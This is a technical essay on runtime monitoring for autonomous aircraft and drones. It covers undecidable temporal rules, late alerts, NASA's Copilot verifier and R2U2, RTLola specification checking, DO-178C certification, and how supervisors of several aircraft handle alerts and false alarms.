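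None of these methods makes the sensors more accurate. If the accelerometer on superARTIS can have an offset of up to 0.01 m/s², the range around its computed position is ±18 m after a minute, and a GPS fault of 10 m falls within that range. Reasoning about the whole flight helps because the same offset affects every reading. If the GPS and computed positions still agree to within 0.5 m after a minute, the offset is at most about 0.0003 m/s², and the range after two minutes shrinks from ±72 m to ±2 m. But this assumes that GPS was right during the first minute. The results also depend on the error limits the engineer set, and reflections like those in the backyard can easily exceed limits chosen for an open sky.

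### Rules that no finite flight can decide

Suppose a specification requires that whenever the remote pilot requests control, the aircraft eventually hands it over:

G (request → F handover)

If a rule requires the aircraft to eventually grant every request from the pilot, a monitor's verdict on it stays inconclusive throughout the flight, even with perfect sensors. While a request is waiting, the aircraft may still grant it. Once it has, the pilot may make another request that the aircraft never grants. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, discuss the same kind of rule for requests to a shared resource, and call monitoring it "futile".

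The best solution is to set a deadline. If the aircraft has to hand over control within two seconds, the monitor can report a violation two seconds after an unanswered request. Someone has to justify the limit, and a harmless handover after 2.1 seconds counts as a violation, but a pilot who needs control cannot wait indefinitely anyway. Grosen and colleagues also add to the inconclusive verdict the shortest time until a conclusive one is possible. Half a second after the request, that would be 1.5 seconds, so the pilot would know how long the absence of a reported violation is uninformative.

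Grosen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check a rule for this problem before the flight if the rule is a deterministic timed automaton, a state machine with clocks in which each event leads to at most one next state. No such algorithm exists for nondeterministic automata. A rule can also pass the check even though the monitor cannot decide part of it. For example, "the aircraft never leaves its area, and eventually grants every request for control" passes because the aircraft could leave its area at any time and make the whole rule false, but the monitor still cannot decide the part about control. Engineers should therefore check each part separately.

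A monitor can decide some rules only in certain flights. For example, a rule might require that every handover request is eventually granted, but only in flights that begin in autonomous mode. A flight that begins under manual control satisfies this rule at once, but one that begins in autonomous mode gets no verdict while it is in progress. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, note that developers usually discard such rules, and show how to verify them partially. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, also argue for keeping them. Keeping them is reasonable as long as the ground station shows when a verdict is no longer possible. After landing, an offline monitor can decide the rule, because any request the aircraft has not granted by then is a violation.

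### Hazards that nobody specified

Baumeister and colleagues justify monitoring on the grounds that nobody can foresee every situation an autonomous aircraft might encounter, but that limit also applies to the people who write the monitor's specification. When two of Amazon's drones flew into a crane's boom in Arizona, a monitor for the geofence, battery, altimeter and nearby air traffic might have detected nothing wrong until the impact. A crane can stand inside the permitted area, and it does not broadcast its position.

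Engineers can reduce the problem by writing rules about effects instead of causes. If a rule requires the drone to stay at least 10 m from anything its forward sensors detect, it covers cranes, trees and kites without naming them. Similarly, a rule that the aircraft must stay within 10 m of its commanded path covers ice, a broken rotor and a shifted load. However, the first rule depends on sensors that can detect a thin cable, and the second triggers an alert only after the fault has pushed the aircraft off course.

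Each accident can also lead to a new rule, which engineers can test on the recording. In Arizona, the second drone hit the crane so soon after the first that a rule written days later would have come too late. A general rule might have helped, such as one requiring aircraft to avoid the area where another had stopped reporting its position without landing. A person who sees the camera image may also notice a crane that no rule covers, which is a reason to give the remote pilot more than a list of alerts.

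### Alerts that come too late

An alert may come too late to be useful even if the rule is correct and the verdict is immediate. Suppose a drone must always have enough charge to fly home. It is 4 km away, flying outwards at 10 m/s and using 2% of its battery per minute. The flight home takes 400 seconds and 13.3% of the charge, so the trigger fires when the charge falls below 13.3%. If ten seconds pass before the drone turns round, it is 4.1 km from home with enough charge for 3.9 km, so it comes down 200 m short.

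A more accurate battery sensor would not change this, because the rule becomes false only when it is too late to comply. The monitor should instead check an earlier condition, such as whether the charge covers the flight home plus a reserve. A ten-second delay uses about 0.7% of the charge, and a headwind can use much more. The reserve also has to cover the time the remote pilot needs, as with the geofence warning.

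Other faults stay hidden until it is too late. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, distinguishes between faults that an observer can infer within a fixed number of steps, faults that eventually show up but with no limit on the delay, and faults whose effects always look like normal behaviour. A broken igniter in a parachute system is of the second kind, because all the readings look normal until the system tries to fire the parachute, when the aircraft is already falling.

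In that case, a test can make the fault visible earlier, but waiting for better readings does not help. If the system sends a weak current through the igniter once a minute, the monitor can detect a broken circuit within a minute, and the remote pilot can land while the aircraft still flies normally. The test cannot show whether someone packed the canopy correctly, so a person has to check that before take-off.

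## NASA's Copilot: proving that the monitor itself is correct

A bug in the monitor can suppress an alert without the remote pilot noticing. The developers of Copilot, NASA's stream-based language, therefore built a tool that proves mathematically that a generated monitor matches its specification.

### From a specification to C code

Copilot descends from Lustre and Lola. Engineers write specifications in Haskell, a functional programming language, and the compiler turns them into C. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, introduce the language with a thermostat, slightly shortened here:

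```
temp :: Stream Word8
temp = extern "temperature" Nothing

ctemp :: Stream Float
ctemp = unsafeCast temp * constant (150.0 / 255.0) - constant 50.0

avgTemp :: Stream Float
avgTemp = sum 5 (replicate 5 19.5 ++ ctemp) / 5.0

spec = do
  trigger "heaton"  (avgTemp < 18.0) [arg avgTemp]
  trigger "heatoff" (avgTemp > 21.0) [arg avgTemp]
```

The input stream `temp` carries one byte per reading, and `ctemp` converts each byte, from 0 to 255, into a temperature from −50 to 100 °C. The expression `replicate 5 19.5 ++ ctemp` puts five values of 19.5 in front of the readings, so the monitor can compute an average from the first step.

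The compiler rejects specifications that read future values or need an unlimited history. From this one it generates code whose core looks like this:

```
static float s0[5] = {19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5};
static size_t s0_idx = 0;

void step(void) {
  if (avgTemp() < 18.0) heaton(avgTemp());
  if (avgTemp() > 21.0) heatoff(avgTemp());
  s0[s0_idx] = temperature * 0.5882353 - 50.0;
  s0_idx = (s0_idx + 1) % 5;
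}
```

The array `s0` is a ring buffer, in which each new value overwrites the oldest. The surrounding software calls `step` once per time step and defines what `heaton` and `heatoff` do. Copilot keeps time and memory constant because the code has no loops or recursion, which limits the number of operations in each call, and the buffer never grows.

If the first two readings are 150 and 95, the monitor behaves as follows:

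| Call of `step` | New reading | Average at the check | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2 °C | 19.5 °C | none |
| 2 | 5.9 °C | 23.2 °C | `heatoff` |
| 3 | the next one | 20.5 °C | none |

The reading of 38.2 °C affects the triggers only at the second call, because `step` checks them before it stores the new value. The specification has the same delay, because its five starting values shift the readings back by five places, so the average covers the five readings before the current one. A comment in the original calls this the average of the last five temperatures, which most readers would take to include the current one. The delay hardly matters for a thermostat, but on an aircraft with one reading per second it would delay an alert by a second.

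### Copilot in flight, and R2U2

NASA uses Copilot on experimental drones and rovers. Adolf and colleagues mention a monitor that checked whether airspeed sensors agreed. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes how engineers produced Copilot monitors for ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous flight. They first wrote each requirement in FRET, a tool with a separate field for each part of a requirement, such as the flight mode in which it applies.

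At NASA's Langley Research Center, Scott and colleagues worked with a team that flew Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors gave an alert before a dangerous change of mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. This early alert helps a remote pilot, who may only have to stay in the current mode. To justify flying the monitors, the team supplied a proof that the C code was correct. The team used randomized tests and memory measurements to show that the monitors would stay within their limits and not crash.

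R2U2, the monitor from NASA's taxiing study, is based on temporal logic instead of stream equations. *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes how the tool builds two observers for each formula about the future. One reports a verdict as soon as the data allow it, and the other reports true, false or maybe at every time step, which also shows that the monitor is still running. A Bayesian network can then combine the verdicts into a diagnosis by calculating how probable each fault is. For a magnetometer, six observers supply the evidence for five possible faults. R2U2 runs in software or on an FPGA, and engineers can load new formulas onto the chip without generating a new circuit. A pilot would probably find a likely cause and its probability more useful than six separate verdicts, but the probabilities depend on how well engineers designed the network.

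### What the verifier proves

One way to trust generated code is to prove once that the compiler is correct for every possible program. Researchers have done this for Vélus, a Lustre compiler, but such projects tend to take several people many years. Scott and colleagues had less than a year and a limited budget. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, leaves the compiler unchanged and checks each program it produces, an approach called translation validation.

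The verifier compares the specification with the C program and tries to prove two statements for every possible input and every time step:

- Both call the same trigger functions with the same arguments.
- The C program crashes exactly when the specification does.

By default, the verifier is stricter and requires that no operation in the C program can have an undefined result.

The proof is a bisimulation, which means that the two programs start in matching states and that each step takes them to matching states again. For a stream s whose ring buffer has k places, the states match at time n if

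s(n + i) = buf[(idx + i) mod k] for i = 0, …, k − 1

where idx is the current position in the buffer. For the thermostat, the verifier first checks the start. All five values of the stream and all five places in the buffer are 19.5, which gives five small proofs, or goals.

It then assumes that the states match at an arbitrary time n. It uses symbols a₀ to a₄ for the values in the buffer instead of concrete temperatures. During one call of `step`, the C program replaces a₀ with 0.5882353 · temperature − 50 and moves the index forward by one. The buffer, read from the new index, then contains a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ and the new value. The specification also drops a₀ and adds the same expression at the end, so the states match at time n + 1. Since n was arbitrary, they match at every later time.

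This second part has 44 goals. Ten concern the values, 30 require that the program never reads or writes outside the buffer, and four require that the two triggers fire under the same conditions with the same arguments. The tool Crucible works out the C program's effect on the symbols, and a solver such as Z3 then tries to prove each goal.

### Errors in the generator

Scott and colleagues developed the verifier on examples from Copilot's own test suite. It led them to eight problems in Copilot, which the developers have since fixed:

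| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe memory access | 2 | the C program accesses a stream's buffer out of bounds |
| incorrect C code | 4 | putting starting values in front of a stream of arrays produces wrong code |
| different meaning in Copilot and C | 2 | the sign of 0 is 0 in Copilot but 1 in C |

An out-of-bounds read is hard to find by testing. If the thermostat read a sixth place in its five-place buffer, the average would include whatever number the computer had stored next to the buffer. That number might be harmless in every test but not on the aircraft. Copilot's developers also test with random inputs, but Scott and colleagues doubt that this would have revealed some of the memory errors.

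If a flight monitor had used the sign of the vertical speed to recognise a climb, its specification would have worked correctly in Copilot's interpreter, but the sign error would have made the C program treat level flight as a climb.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof covers an intermediate form of the C program, not the machine code that runs on the aircraft. The verifier produces this form using the compiler Clang with optimisation switched off. Engineers may compile the same program with optimisation, or with another compiler, and have to trust that its behaviour stays the same. They also have to trust Crucible and the verifier's model of Copilot, which the verifier's developers compared with the interpreter by hand.

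The proof requires that the functions in the surrounding software that respond to triggers leave the monitor's memory unchanged. It does not cover how often that software calls `step`, so it holds whether five readings span five seconds, at one call per second, or half a second, at ten calls per second.

Decimal numbers are another weak point, because solvers handle them poorly. The verifier therefore treats operations such as division and square root as unknown functions, and shows only that both programs apply the same ones in the same order. This was enough for a monitor that checks whether a drone stays well clear of other aircraft. One of its equations gives the time until two aircraft are closest to each other horizontally:

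t = −(s · v) / (v · v)

where s is their relative position and v their relative velocity. For an aircraft 3 km ahead that approaches at 100 m/s, t is 30 seconds. The solver needed less than a second for the main goal, that the alert fires in C exactly when it fires in the specification. But the monitor receives its distance and time limits as inputs. If the surrounding software supplied zeros by mistake, the monitor would miss almost every conflict and the proof would still be valid.

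Integer addition can overflow. A signed 32-bit integer x can be at most 2³¹ − 1, so x + 42 has a defined result in C only if x is less than 2³¹ − 42. (The paper prints 2³¹ − 32, presumably by mistake, which would allow ten values that overflow.) The verifier rejects a monitor with such an addition unless the engineer states that x stays below the limit. The verifier then assumes the statement is true, so somebody has to make sure during the flight that x stays below the limit.

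### Assumptions and assertions in Lola

Work on RTLola has approached these problems separately. For the generated code, *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) presents a compiler that translates Lola into the programming language Rust and adds annotations that let a separate tool, Viper, verify the result. The paper leaves an extension to RTLola, with its real-time features, as future work. Schirmer's general statement that the translation from specification to code is formally proven is therefore true of Lola, but this work does not establish it for RTLola.

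His own tool, SpecVerifier, looks for mistakes in the specification. Engineers add assumptions about the input and assertions about the output, and the tool tries to prove that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do. This is part of his example for a fuel warning:

```
input fuel: Float64
assume <a5> fuel > 0.0 and fuel < fuel[-1, fuel + 0.1]

output start_fuel := start_fuel[-1, fuel]
output fuel_level := 1.0 - (start_fuel - fuel) / start_fuel
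output fuel_warning := fuel_level < 0.25

assert <a5> start_fuel >= fuel
        and (fuel_warning[-1, false] -> fuel_warning)
```

In Lola, `fuel[-1, d]` is the previous value of `fuel`, or `d` if there is none. The assumption is that the fuel is above zero and falls with every reading. The assertion is that the fuel never exceeds its starting level and that the warning stays on once it comes on.

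An earlier version computed `fuel_level` as (start_fuel − fuel) / start_fuel, which is the fraction of fuel used. With 100 litres at the start and 80 left, that fraction is 0.2 and the warning is on. With 70 litres left, it is 0.3 and the warning turns off, which violates the assertion. SpecVerifier reported a counterexample that exposed the mistake. The fuel warnings printed by Adolf and colleagues have the same fault, so it was probably more than a slip in preparing their paper.

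Like CopilotVerifier, the tool uses induction. It checks the first positions, where default values replace missing readings. It then checks an arbitrary position in the middle, where it may use the assertions already proved for earlier positions. It also checks the end of the recording, because Lola specifications can refer to future values.

Schirmer applied it to ten specifications based on interviews with DLR engineers. These had been tested on log files and in simulation and were considered correct. He found errors in four, including a possible division by zero and a missing absolute value. One check for a frozen accelerometer compared the latest readings with one another and used 0.0 for any that did not exist yet. If the first real reading was also 0.0, the monitor would have declared a working sensor frozen. In a fifth specification, two sensors could each receive a trust value of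 exactly 50%, so the monitor would have recommended both. The engineers have to close this gap in the design by deciding which sensor takes priority.

The method can reject a correct specification. In one example, a stream is always 0, and the engineer asserts that it never exceeds 100. The induction step uses only that assertion, so the solver tries a previous value of 95, adds an input of 10, and reports a violation that can never happen. Asserting the stronger limit of 10 would solve the problem, because the specification resets the stream to 0 after any value up to 10. CopilotVerifier similarly cannot prove on its own that an index alternating between 1 and 0 stays within a two-element array.

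### When an assumption fails in flight

The assumption in the fuel example is stricter than necessary, because two harmless equal readings in a row violate it. The same proof would work with the weaker assumption that the fuel never rises, but even that can fail when fuel sloshes in the tank.

Schirmer therefore has the monitor check the assumptions during the flight, and check an assertion only while a broken assumption could affect it. Suppose the assumption is that speeds stay between −20 and 20, and the assertion is that the average of the last three speeds is at most 20. A reading of 30 breaks the assumption and affects three averages, so the monitor checks the assertion three times and then stops. The assertion still holds if the readings are 30, 10 and 10, which average 16.7, but the monitor reports a violation if they are 30, 20 and 20, which average 23.3.

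He compared this with a monitor that always checks everything, using recordings of ten million events. When no assumption failed, his version was between 8% and 64% faster. When every event violated the assumptions, it was 19% to 34% slower, because it had to check all the assertions and also track the violations. The method suits cases where the assumptions are simple and rarely fail, and the assertions take a lot of computation to check.

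Some violations have permanent effects. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres but the first reading is 50. The second reading is higher than the first, so the assumption fails once. The monitor calculates every percentage from the first reading, so the 25% warning comes at 12.5 litres instead of 25. Once half the fuel is gone, all the assertions hold again, but the warning will still be late. The remote pilot would need to know about the early violation for the rest of the flight.

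### Certification and tool qualification

DO-178C, the usual development standard for software on board an aircraft, sets objectives for planning, requirements, code and tests. The worst effect of a failure determines the software's level, from A for catastrophic to D for minor, and the level determines how many objectives apply. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (2024), Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues point out that run-time assurance may lower the level of a complex function, but that the monitor guarding it must meet the highest level the function requires.

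They go through 16 of the objectives for a monitor that validates position broadcasts from other aircraft, one of the VoloDrone specifications. The requirements in ordinary language become the standard's high-level requirements, the RTLola specification its low-level requirements, and a new compiler generates the source code in Rust. The main objectives fall into five groups:

| Objective | Evidence from RTLola | What remains to be shown |
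|---|---|---|
| high-level requirements exist | none; engineers write them as usual | that they are complete and correct |
| low-level requirements are accurate and consistent | a formal meaning, and a check for circular equations | that the outputs don't contradict each other |
| each requirement is traceable to the code | an identifier that the compiler copies into the code | that the linked texts mean the same |
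| source code complies with the specification | automatic translation, with comments and diagrams for reviewers | that the compiler made no mistake |
| executable code complies with the specification | automatic translation, tests, and certified Rust compilers | that the tests cover enough |

The comments state which equation each function computes, why the monitor needs a given amount of memory, and which functions call each other. A reviewer can compare these comments with RTLola's dependency graph.

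A monitor can evaluate two streams and still recommend incompatible actions, as Schirmer's example with the two sensors shows. Torens and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about consistency when they write that conflicts between requirements are not an issue for stream monitoring, because the compiler makes sure that the monitor can evaluate all the streams.

For several objectives, the only reason given is that automated compilation ensures compliance, which assumes that the compiler is correct. An authority can accept that assumption if the manufacturer qualifies the compiler under DO-330, the standard for software tools. Qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough to replace checks that people would otherwise have to make. It has five levels, and the requirements depend on the aircraft software's level and on the harm the tool could do. A code generator falls under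 the strictest of three criteria, because it could insert an error into software that runs on the aircraft.

Torens and colleagues leave qualification to future work. They claim no credit for the fact that a tool generated the code, so people would have to review and test it like any other code. They also leave open how to certify the logic that decides what happens after the monitor reports a violation.

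Copilot's verifier offers another option because it could miss an error but could not introduce one. It can list every proof goal with an explanation and its formula, and engineers can arrange the goals in a diagram that connects the overall claim to the individual proofs. Scott and colleagues are still working out what form this evidence should take for auditors.

### Three questions about a correct monitor

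"Correct" can refer to three different relationships, and each needs its own evidence:

| Question | Evidence | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code match the specification? | a proof for every possible input | at the tools and compilers that engineers have to trust |
| Does the specification match the requirement? | proved assertions, tests on recordings, and review | at properties that nobody wrote down or tested |
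| Does the requirement capture the hazard? | risk assessment, flight experience and accident reports | at situations that nobody foresaw |

The certification paper contains examples of all three problems, though some may be printing errors. Its specification computes an angle as arctan(370.4 / (range − 370.4)), with the range in metres. The printed Rust code lacks the parentheses and computes 370.4 / range − arctan(370.4). At two nautical miles, the specification gives 6.3° and the code gives −84°. A comment directly above the code contains the correct formula, so a careful reviewer could notice the difference. A verifier like Copilot's would reject the code even without a definition of arctangent, because the operations come in a different order.

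No such proof would reveal the mistakes in the specification itself. The requirement is that the directions to another aircraft from two sensors must not differ by more than a certain angle. As printed, the trigger fires when the angle is within the limit, the same inversion as in the autopilot check from DLR's early work. More seriously, the specification has no input from the second sensor. Its "bearing error" is the formula for the permitted error and depends only on the distance, so a false broadcast would produce the same result as a genuine one at the same distance. An assertion could expose the inverted trigger if someone thought to write it, but the missing sensor is easiest to find by comparing the specification with the requirement.

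A subtler mismatch is that the system must validate each broadcast position at least every ten seconds, but the specification only checks every ten seconds whether a validation took place in the previous ten. If one validation happens after 0.1 seconds and the next after 19.9, each period contains one, so the monitor reports no violation despite the 19.8-second gap. At 600 knots, the highest closing speed in the standard, the aircraft come 6.1 km closer in that time, instead of the intended 3.1 km in ten seconds. Checking the same ten-second window every second would limit undetected gaps to about 11 seconds.

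Even the correct ten-second rule depends on a judgement about the danger, because it assumes that the drone flies at no more than 200 knots and the other aircraft at no more than 400. It also applies only to aircraft that broadcast their position. A glider without a transponder, like a crane, broadcasts nothing, so a monitor that meets every requirement would still miss it.

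## One supervisor, several aircraft: what people do with alerts

A correct alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, but air taxi developers do not want to pay a remote pilot for each aircraft. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-seat air taxi without a cockpit and plans to have one supervisor on the ground watch three at once. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers this ratio essential to making the service affordable. A supervisor who receives an alert about one aircraft must then divide their attention between it and the other two.

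### Four days in simulated airspace

In July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that it had tested the ratio in a simulation with NASA. Engineers connected the company's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a full-scale airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated aircraft flew fixed instrument-flight routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, among conventional traffic. Air traffic controllers spoke directly with Wisk's supervisors and used only their existing tools and procedures.

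The simulation lasted four days, Paul Brinkmann reports in the magazine Aerospace America. Wisk and NASA prepared scenarios for normal flight and emergencies. An aircraft might have to break off its approach and land somewhere else, and at times one supervisor had to deal with more than one emergency.

The team recorded how quickly the supervisors responded to communications, how long tasks were delayed, and how well the supervisors understood the situation. It measured workload with two rating scales. NASA's Task Load Index covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration, while the Bedford scale measures how much spare mental capacity a person has.

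Wisk presents the simulation as evidence that the ratio is feasible, but its announcement contains none of these measurements. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated at a time or per day. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the supervisors handled two emergencies comfortably or barely. Wisk's business depends on the ratio being feasible, so it is somewhat reassuring that NASA helped evaluate the findings.

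The published accounts do not mention a formal stream-based monitor. They also do not explain how the supervisors learned that something was wrong, which is the most important missing detail for anyone designing a monitor. The supervisors might have seen an alert, noticed a change on the display or heard from a controller. According to AIN, Wisk has not said when it might repeat the exercise with real aircraft.

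### Three, four or a hundred

NASA's Langley Research Center had already looked at larger numbers of aircraft. Aerospace America describes findings that Politowicz and his co-authors presented in January 2026. The team flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then simulated flights in which one person monitored several aircraft. The participants could concentrate on only one problem at a time and said they would need more automation for the routine parts of a flight so that they could deal with emergencies. When the team showed them still images of a display with ten aircraft, they worried about the amount of information. The team concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task.

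The finding about ten aircraft comes from opinions about still images, not from measured mistakes, and the team did not locate a limit between four and ten. One consultant in the audience concluded that more than four aircraft would be a problem, which goes further than the evidence. Politowicz said the number depends on what the supervisor has to do.

Delivery drones illustrate his point. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots from the delivery company Wing on the company's simulator. Each pilot was responsible for 25 to 30 drones in flight in one trial and 80 to 100 in the other. Both trials lasted an hour and included an encounter with one crewed aircraft, another with two, and a change to bad weather. Body sensors, an eye tracker and a microphone provided data for estimating workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload.

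Overall workload did not differ significantly between the trials and generally stayed in the normal range. Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. The results are encouraging, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. The busy trial had data from six pilots, so only a large difference would have been significant. Every pilot also did the busy trial second, so practice may have offset the effect of the extra drones.

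The pilots also had little to do for each drone. Wing's drones respond to most unexpected events without help, and the pilots in the trials did not have to talk to the staff at the drones' bases. Adams later told a NASA working group that communication affected workload more than the number of drones did, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). Wisk's supervisors had to talk to air traffic control, so a person who can manage 100 delivery drones might struggle with four air taxis.

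The same summary shows that workload alone can be a misleading measure of success. When two crewed aircraft appeared, the pilots' workload was at its lowest of the hour, but their awareness of the situation got worse.

Older estimates vary just as widely. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, list experiments that put the limit at two, four, five or eight aircraft, and mention that the delivery company Zipline has used one person for 24. In earlier NASA slides, Sadler and Brandt associate several aircraft per pilot with more workload and less awareness, but also say that the number depends on the automation and the task.

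### When problems arrive together

The working group that heard Adams's talk brings together government, industry and universities. Formerly the m:N Working Group, for m people and N aircraft, it is now called Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations. It wants to find out how few people can safely oversee a growing number of aircraft without having too much or too little to do. Aptima (2026), the company that organises its meetings, says the answer also depends on the surrounding traffic, the size of the area and the person's role.

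One of its subgroups has added a third letter, E, for exceptions, which are events that require a person to step in. It classifies exceptions by seven characteristics and plans to simulate how they queue. A fleet with many aircraft and few exceptions may be easier to supervise than three aircraft that all need help at once. Other subgroups are working on how to divide tasks among a crew, how to show that an operation is safe, and which rules are missing for small drones.

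The group has identified radio as one of the obstacles. Instrument flight traditionally assumes one pilot for each aircraft, who talks to the controller by voice. A supervisor with three aircraft can have only one conversation at a time, and a spoken alert may start in the middle of it. The group has suggested flying under rules closer to those for visual flight, having controllers approve certain areas in advance, or going back to one pilot per aircraft when necessary.

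For its own flights, NASA Langley plans to hand a troubled aircraft over to another person who can concentrate on it. Aptima's summary describes this as a way to reduce risk, but the new person first has to find out what is wrong. A monitor could help by passing on which trigger fired, when it fired, and the values that caused it.

The working group's list of problems that affect every aircraft at once includes weather, GPS, the radio link and software faults. If each aircraft has its own monitor, a GPS failure across the area produces three alerts with one cause. A single monitor on the ground could avoid this by keeping one stream instance per aircraft, counting the instances with bad GPS and sending one message that names all three aircraft. RTLola can already combine values across instances, as it did in the landing-site check. The working group lists robust system health monitoring as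 a design topic to explore, but that is not a test of formal monitors.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

How often a supervisor should believe an alert depends on how rare the hazard is. The following figures are illustrative. Three aircraft fly for eight hours, which makes 24 flight hours. A real hazard occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor detects 99% of them. It also raises a false alarm once in 10 flight hours. The shift then brings

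24 · 0.1 = 2.4 false alarms and 24 · 0.001 · 0.99 ≈ 0.024 true ones

If h is the rate of hazards, d the share that the monitor detects and f the rate of false alarms, the probability that an alert is real is

d · h / (d · h + f) = 0.00099 / 0.10099 ≈ 1%

The monitor detects 99% of hazards, but 99 of every 100 alerts it raises are false. On average, a supervisor works 42 shifts and answers about 100 false alarms before the first real one.

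Better detection hardly changes this, as a comparison of four monitors shows:

| Monitor | True alerts per shift | False alarms per shift | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| as above | 0.024 | 2.4 | 1% |
| detects every hazard | 0.024 | 2.4 | 1% |
| one tenth of the false alarms | 0.024 | 0.24 | 9% |
| one hundredth of the false alarms, detects 90% | 0.022 | 0.024 | 47% |

The last monitor misses ten times as many hazards as the first, but a supervisor has much better reason to take its alerts seriously. Which monitor is safer depends on how the supervisor responds to alerts.

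Alerts may still be worth checking even if only one in a hundred is real. If each check takes five minutes, false alarms take up 12 minutes of the supervisor's shift, which is little time to spend on finding a real hazard. But this works only when the hazard leaves five minutes for a check. When an aircraft is heading towards its geofence, the supervisor has a few seconds and must act before checking, so 99 of 100 interventions would be unnecessary. If the aircraft is carrying passengers, each unnecessary intervention might divert their flight.

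Adding aircraft increases the number of alerts without changing the share that are real. With 90 aircraft instead of three, the same monitor would produce 72 false alarms in eight hours, and checking them would take six hours, or 75% of the shift. Chancey and Politowicz cite research suggesting that performance drops significantly once a task takes up more than 70% of a person's time. This false-alarm rate would therefore be unworkable with a fleet of delivery drones, although it is only annoying with three air taxis.

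### What people learn from alerts

Human-factors researchers distinguish between acting on an alert (compliance) and trusting the system when it is silent (reliance). Frequent false alarms weaken compliance, so people respond later or stop responding. Alerts that rarely fail strengthen reliance, and people may stop looking for problems themselves, a tendency the EU's AI Act also mentions.

The illustrative monitor could produce both effects in the same person. The supervisor learns from a hundred false alarms that an alert usually means nothing. The monitor also misses one hazard in a hundred, which works out to one miss every 4,167 shifts, or about 19 years at 220 shifts a year. Most supervisors would therefore never experience a missed hazard, and would have good reason to trust the monitor when it gives no alert. But that miss rate applies only to hazards in the specification. The monitor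 would also give no alert for a crane that no rule covers, and a supervisor who had stopped looking at the camera image would not see it.

The Wisk, Wing and Langley work gives no figure for either effect among supervisors of several autonomous aircraft. The Wing pilots had to find the crewed aircraft on a traffic display by themselves, and nobody varied the reliability of an alert. Wisk has not published the response times it measured, which might show a delay after false alarms if the scenarios included any.

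There is more evidence on how an alert affects a person's awareness of the other aircraft, because every alert is an interruption and experiments have tested the effects of interruptions. In one experiment that Chancey and Politowicz review, students watched one, two or three videos of aircraft, and half of the students were interrupted. The interrupted students understood the situation significantly less well, but they did not perceive individual details significantly worse. In another, students noticed more changes when they were not interrupted. In a third, experts supervised several vehicles. Those who paid more attention to a chat window performed worse, but their answers about the situation were not significantly less accurate.

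Chancey and Politowicz designed a larger experiment for air taxis. Pilots and people who have flown drones watch ten-minute recordings of two or four aircraft. A memory task interrupts them for different lengths of time and at different intervals. The recording stops at certain moments, and they report details such as each aircraft's position, altitude and heading. As of October 2024, eight of the planned 30 participants had taken part and there were no findings to present.

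Memory tasks are a fair substitute for troubleshooting one aircraft, because both occupy the mind while the others keep flying. They are less suitable for studying trust, because the interruption is never an alert that might be false. Chancey and Politowicz also point out that boredom and complacency can reduce awareness when there is too little to do. With three aircraft and 12 minutes of false alarms in eight hours, too little work may be a greater danger than too much.

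### More than a red light

A supervisor who returns to the other aircraft after an interruption needs to see quickly what has changed, and a list of past alerts shows this poorly. *Real-time Visualization of Stream-based Monitoring Data* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that connects RTLola to a graphics program, which draws the monitor's data in two or three dimensions during flight. The prototype shows a drone's battery charge, speed and position. A marker on the map can show several values at once, such as the drone's position and, through the marker's colour, its battery charge.

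Engineers write additional output streams that determine what the graphics program shows in each plot, and the monitor computes these streams together with its checks. One stream contains the markers, and others set the range of each axis. The monitor also receives input streams from the graphics program with the user's zoom level and which plots are visible, so it can adapt the data.

Without such filtering, markers quickly pile up. The monitor therefore sends a new one only if it would be far enough from the previous one on the screen, or if the battery charge has changed enough:

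√(Δx² + Δy²) > τ_gps or Δc > τ_charge

Here Δx and Δy are distances in pixels, Δc is the change in charge, and each τ is a threshold. Suppose a plot is 800 pixels wide and shows 2 km, so 10 pixels correspond to 25 m, and markers must be more than 10 pixels apart. A drone that flies straight across the plot at 20 m/s and reports its position 20 times a second moves 1 m between reports, so the monitor forwards about one position in 25. If the user zooms in to 200 m, 10 pixels correspond to 2.5 m, and the monitor forwards every third position.

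The second condition in the printed specification contains a mistake. It subtracts the old charge from the new one, so Δc is negative while the battery drains and cannot exceed a positive threshold. If a drone hovered in one place, its marker would keep the colour of a fuller battery while the charge ran down. Taking the absolute value would correct this. The mistake also shows a disadvantage of putting the display into the specification, because the display streams then need the same testing as the safety checks.

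Baumeister and colleagues also give critical information priority. In a simple plot, a harmless new marker can cover a red one that marks a fault. Their monitor stores the last critical marker and holds back harmless markers that would overlap it. While a fault lasts, the monitor can also stop averaging and send every reading, because the person watching will probably want the details.

This protects the warning, but the monitor stores only the latest critical marker, so a later one can cover an earlier one. If a fault disappears while the drone is hovering, the red marker stays because the monitor suppresses the harmless marker that would replace it. The supervisor then can't tell a current fault from a past one. Showing the marker's age would help.

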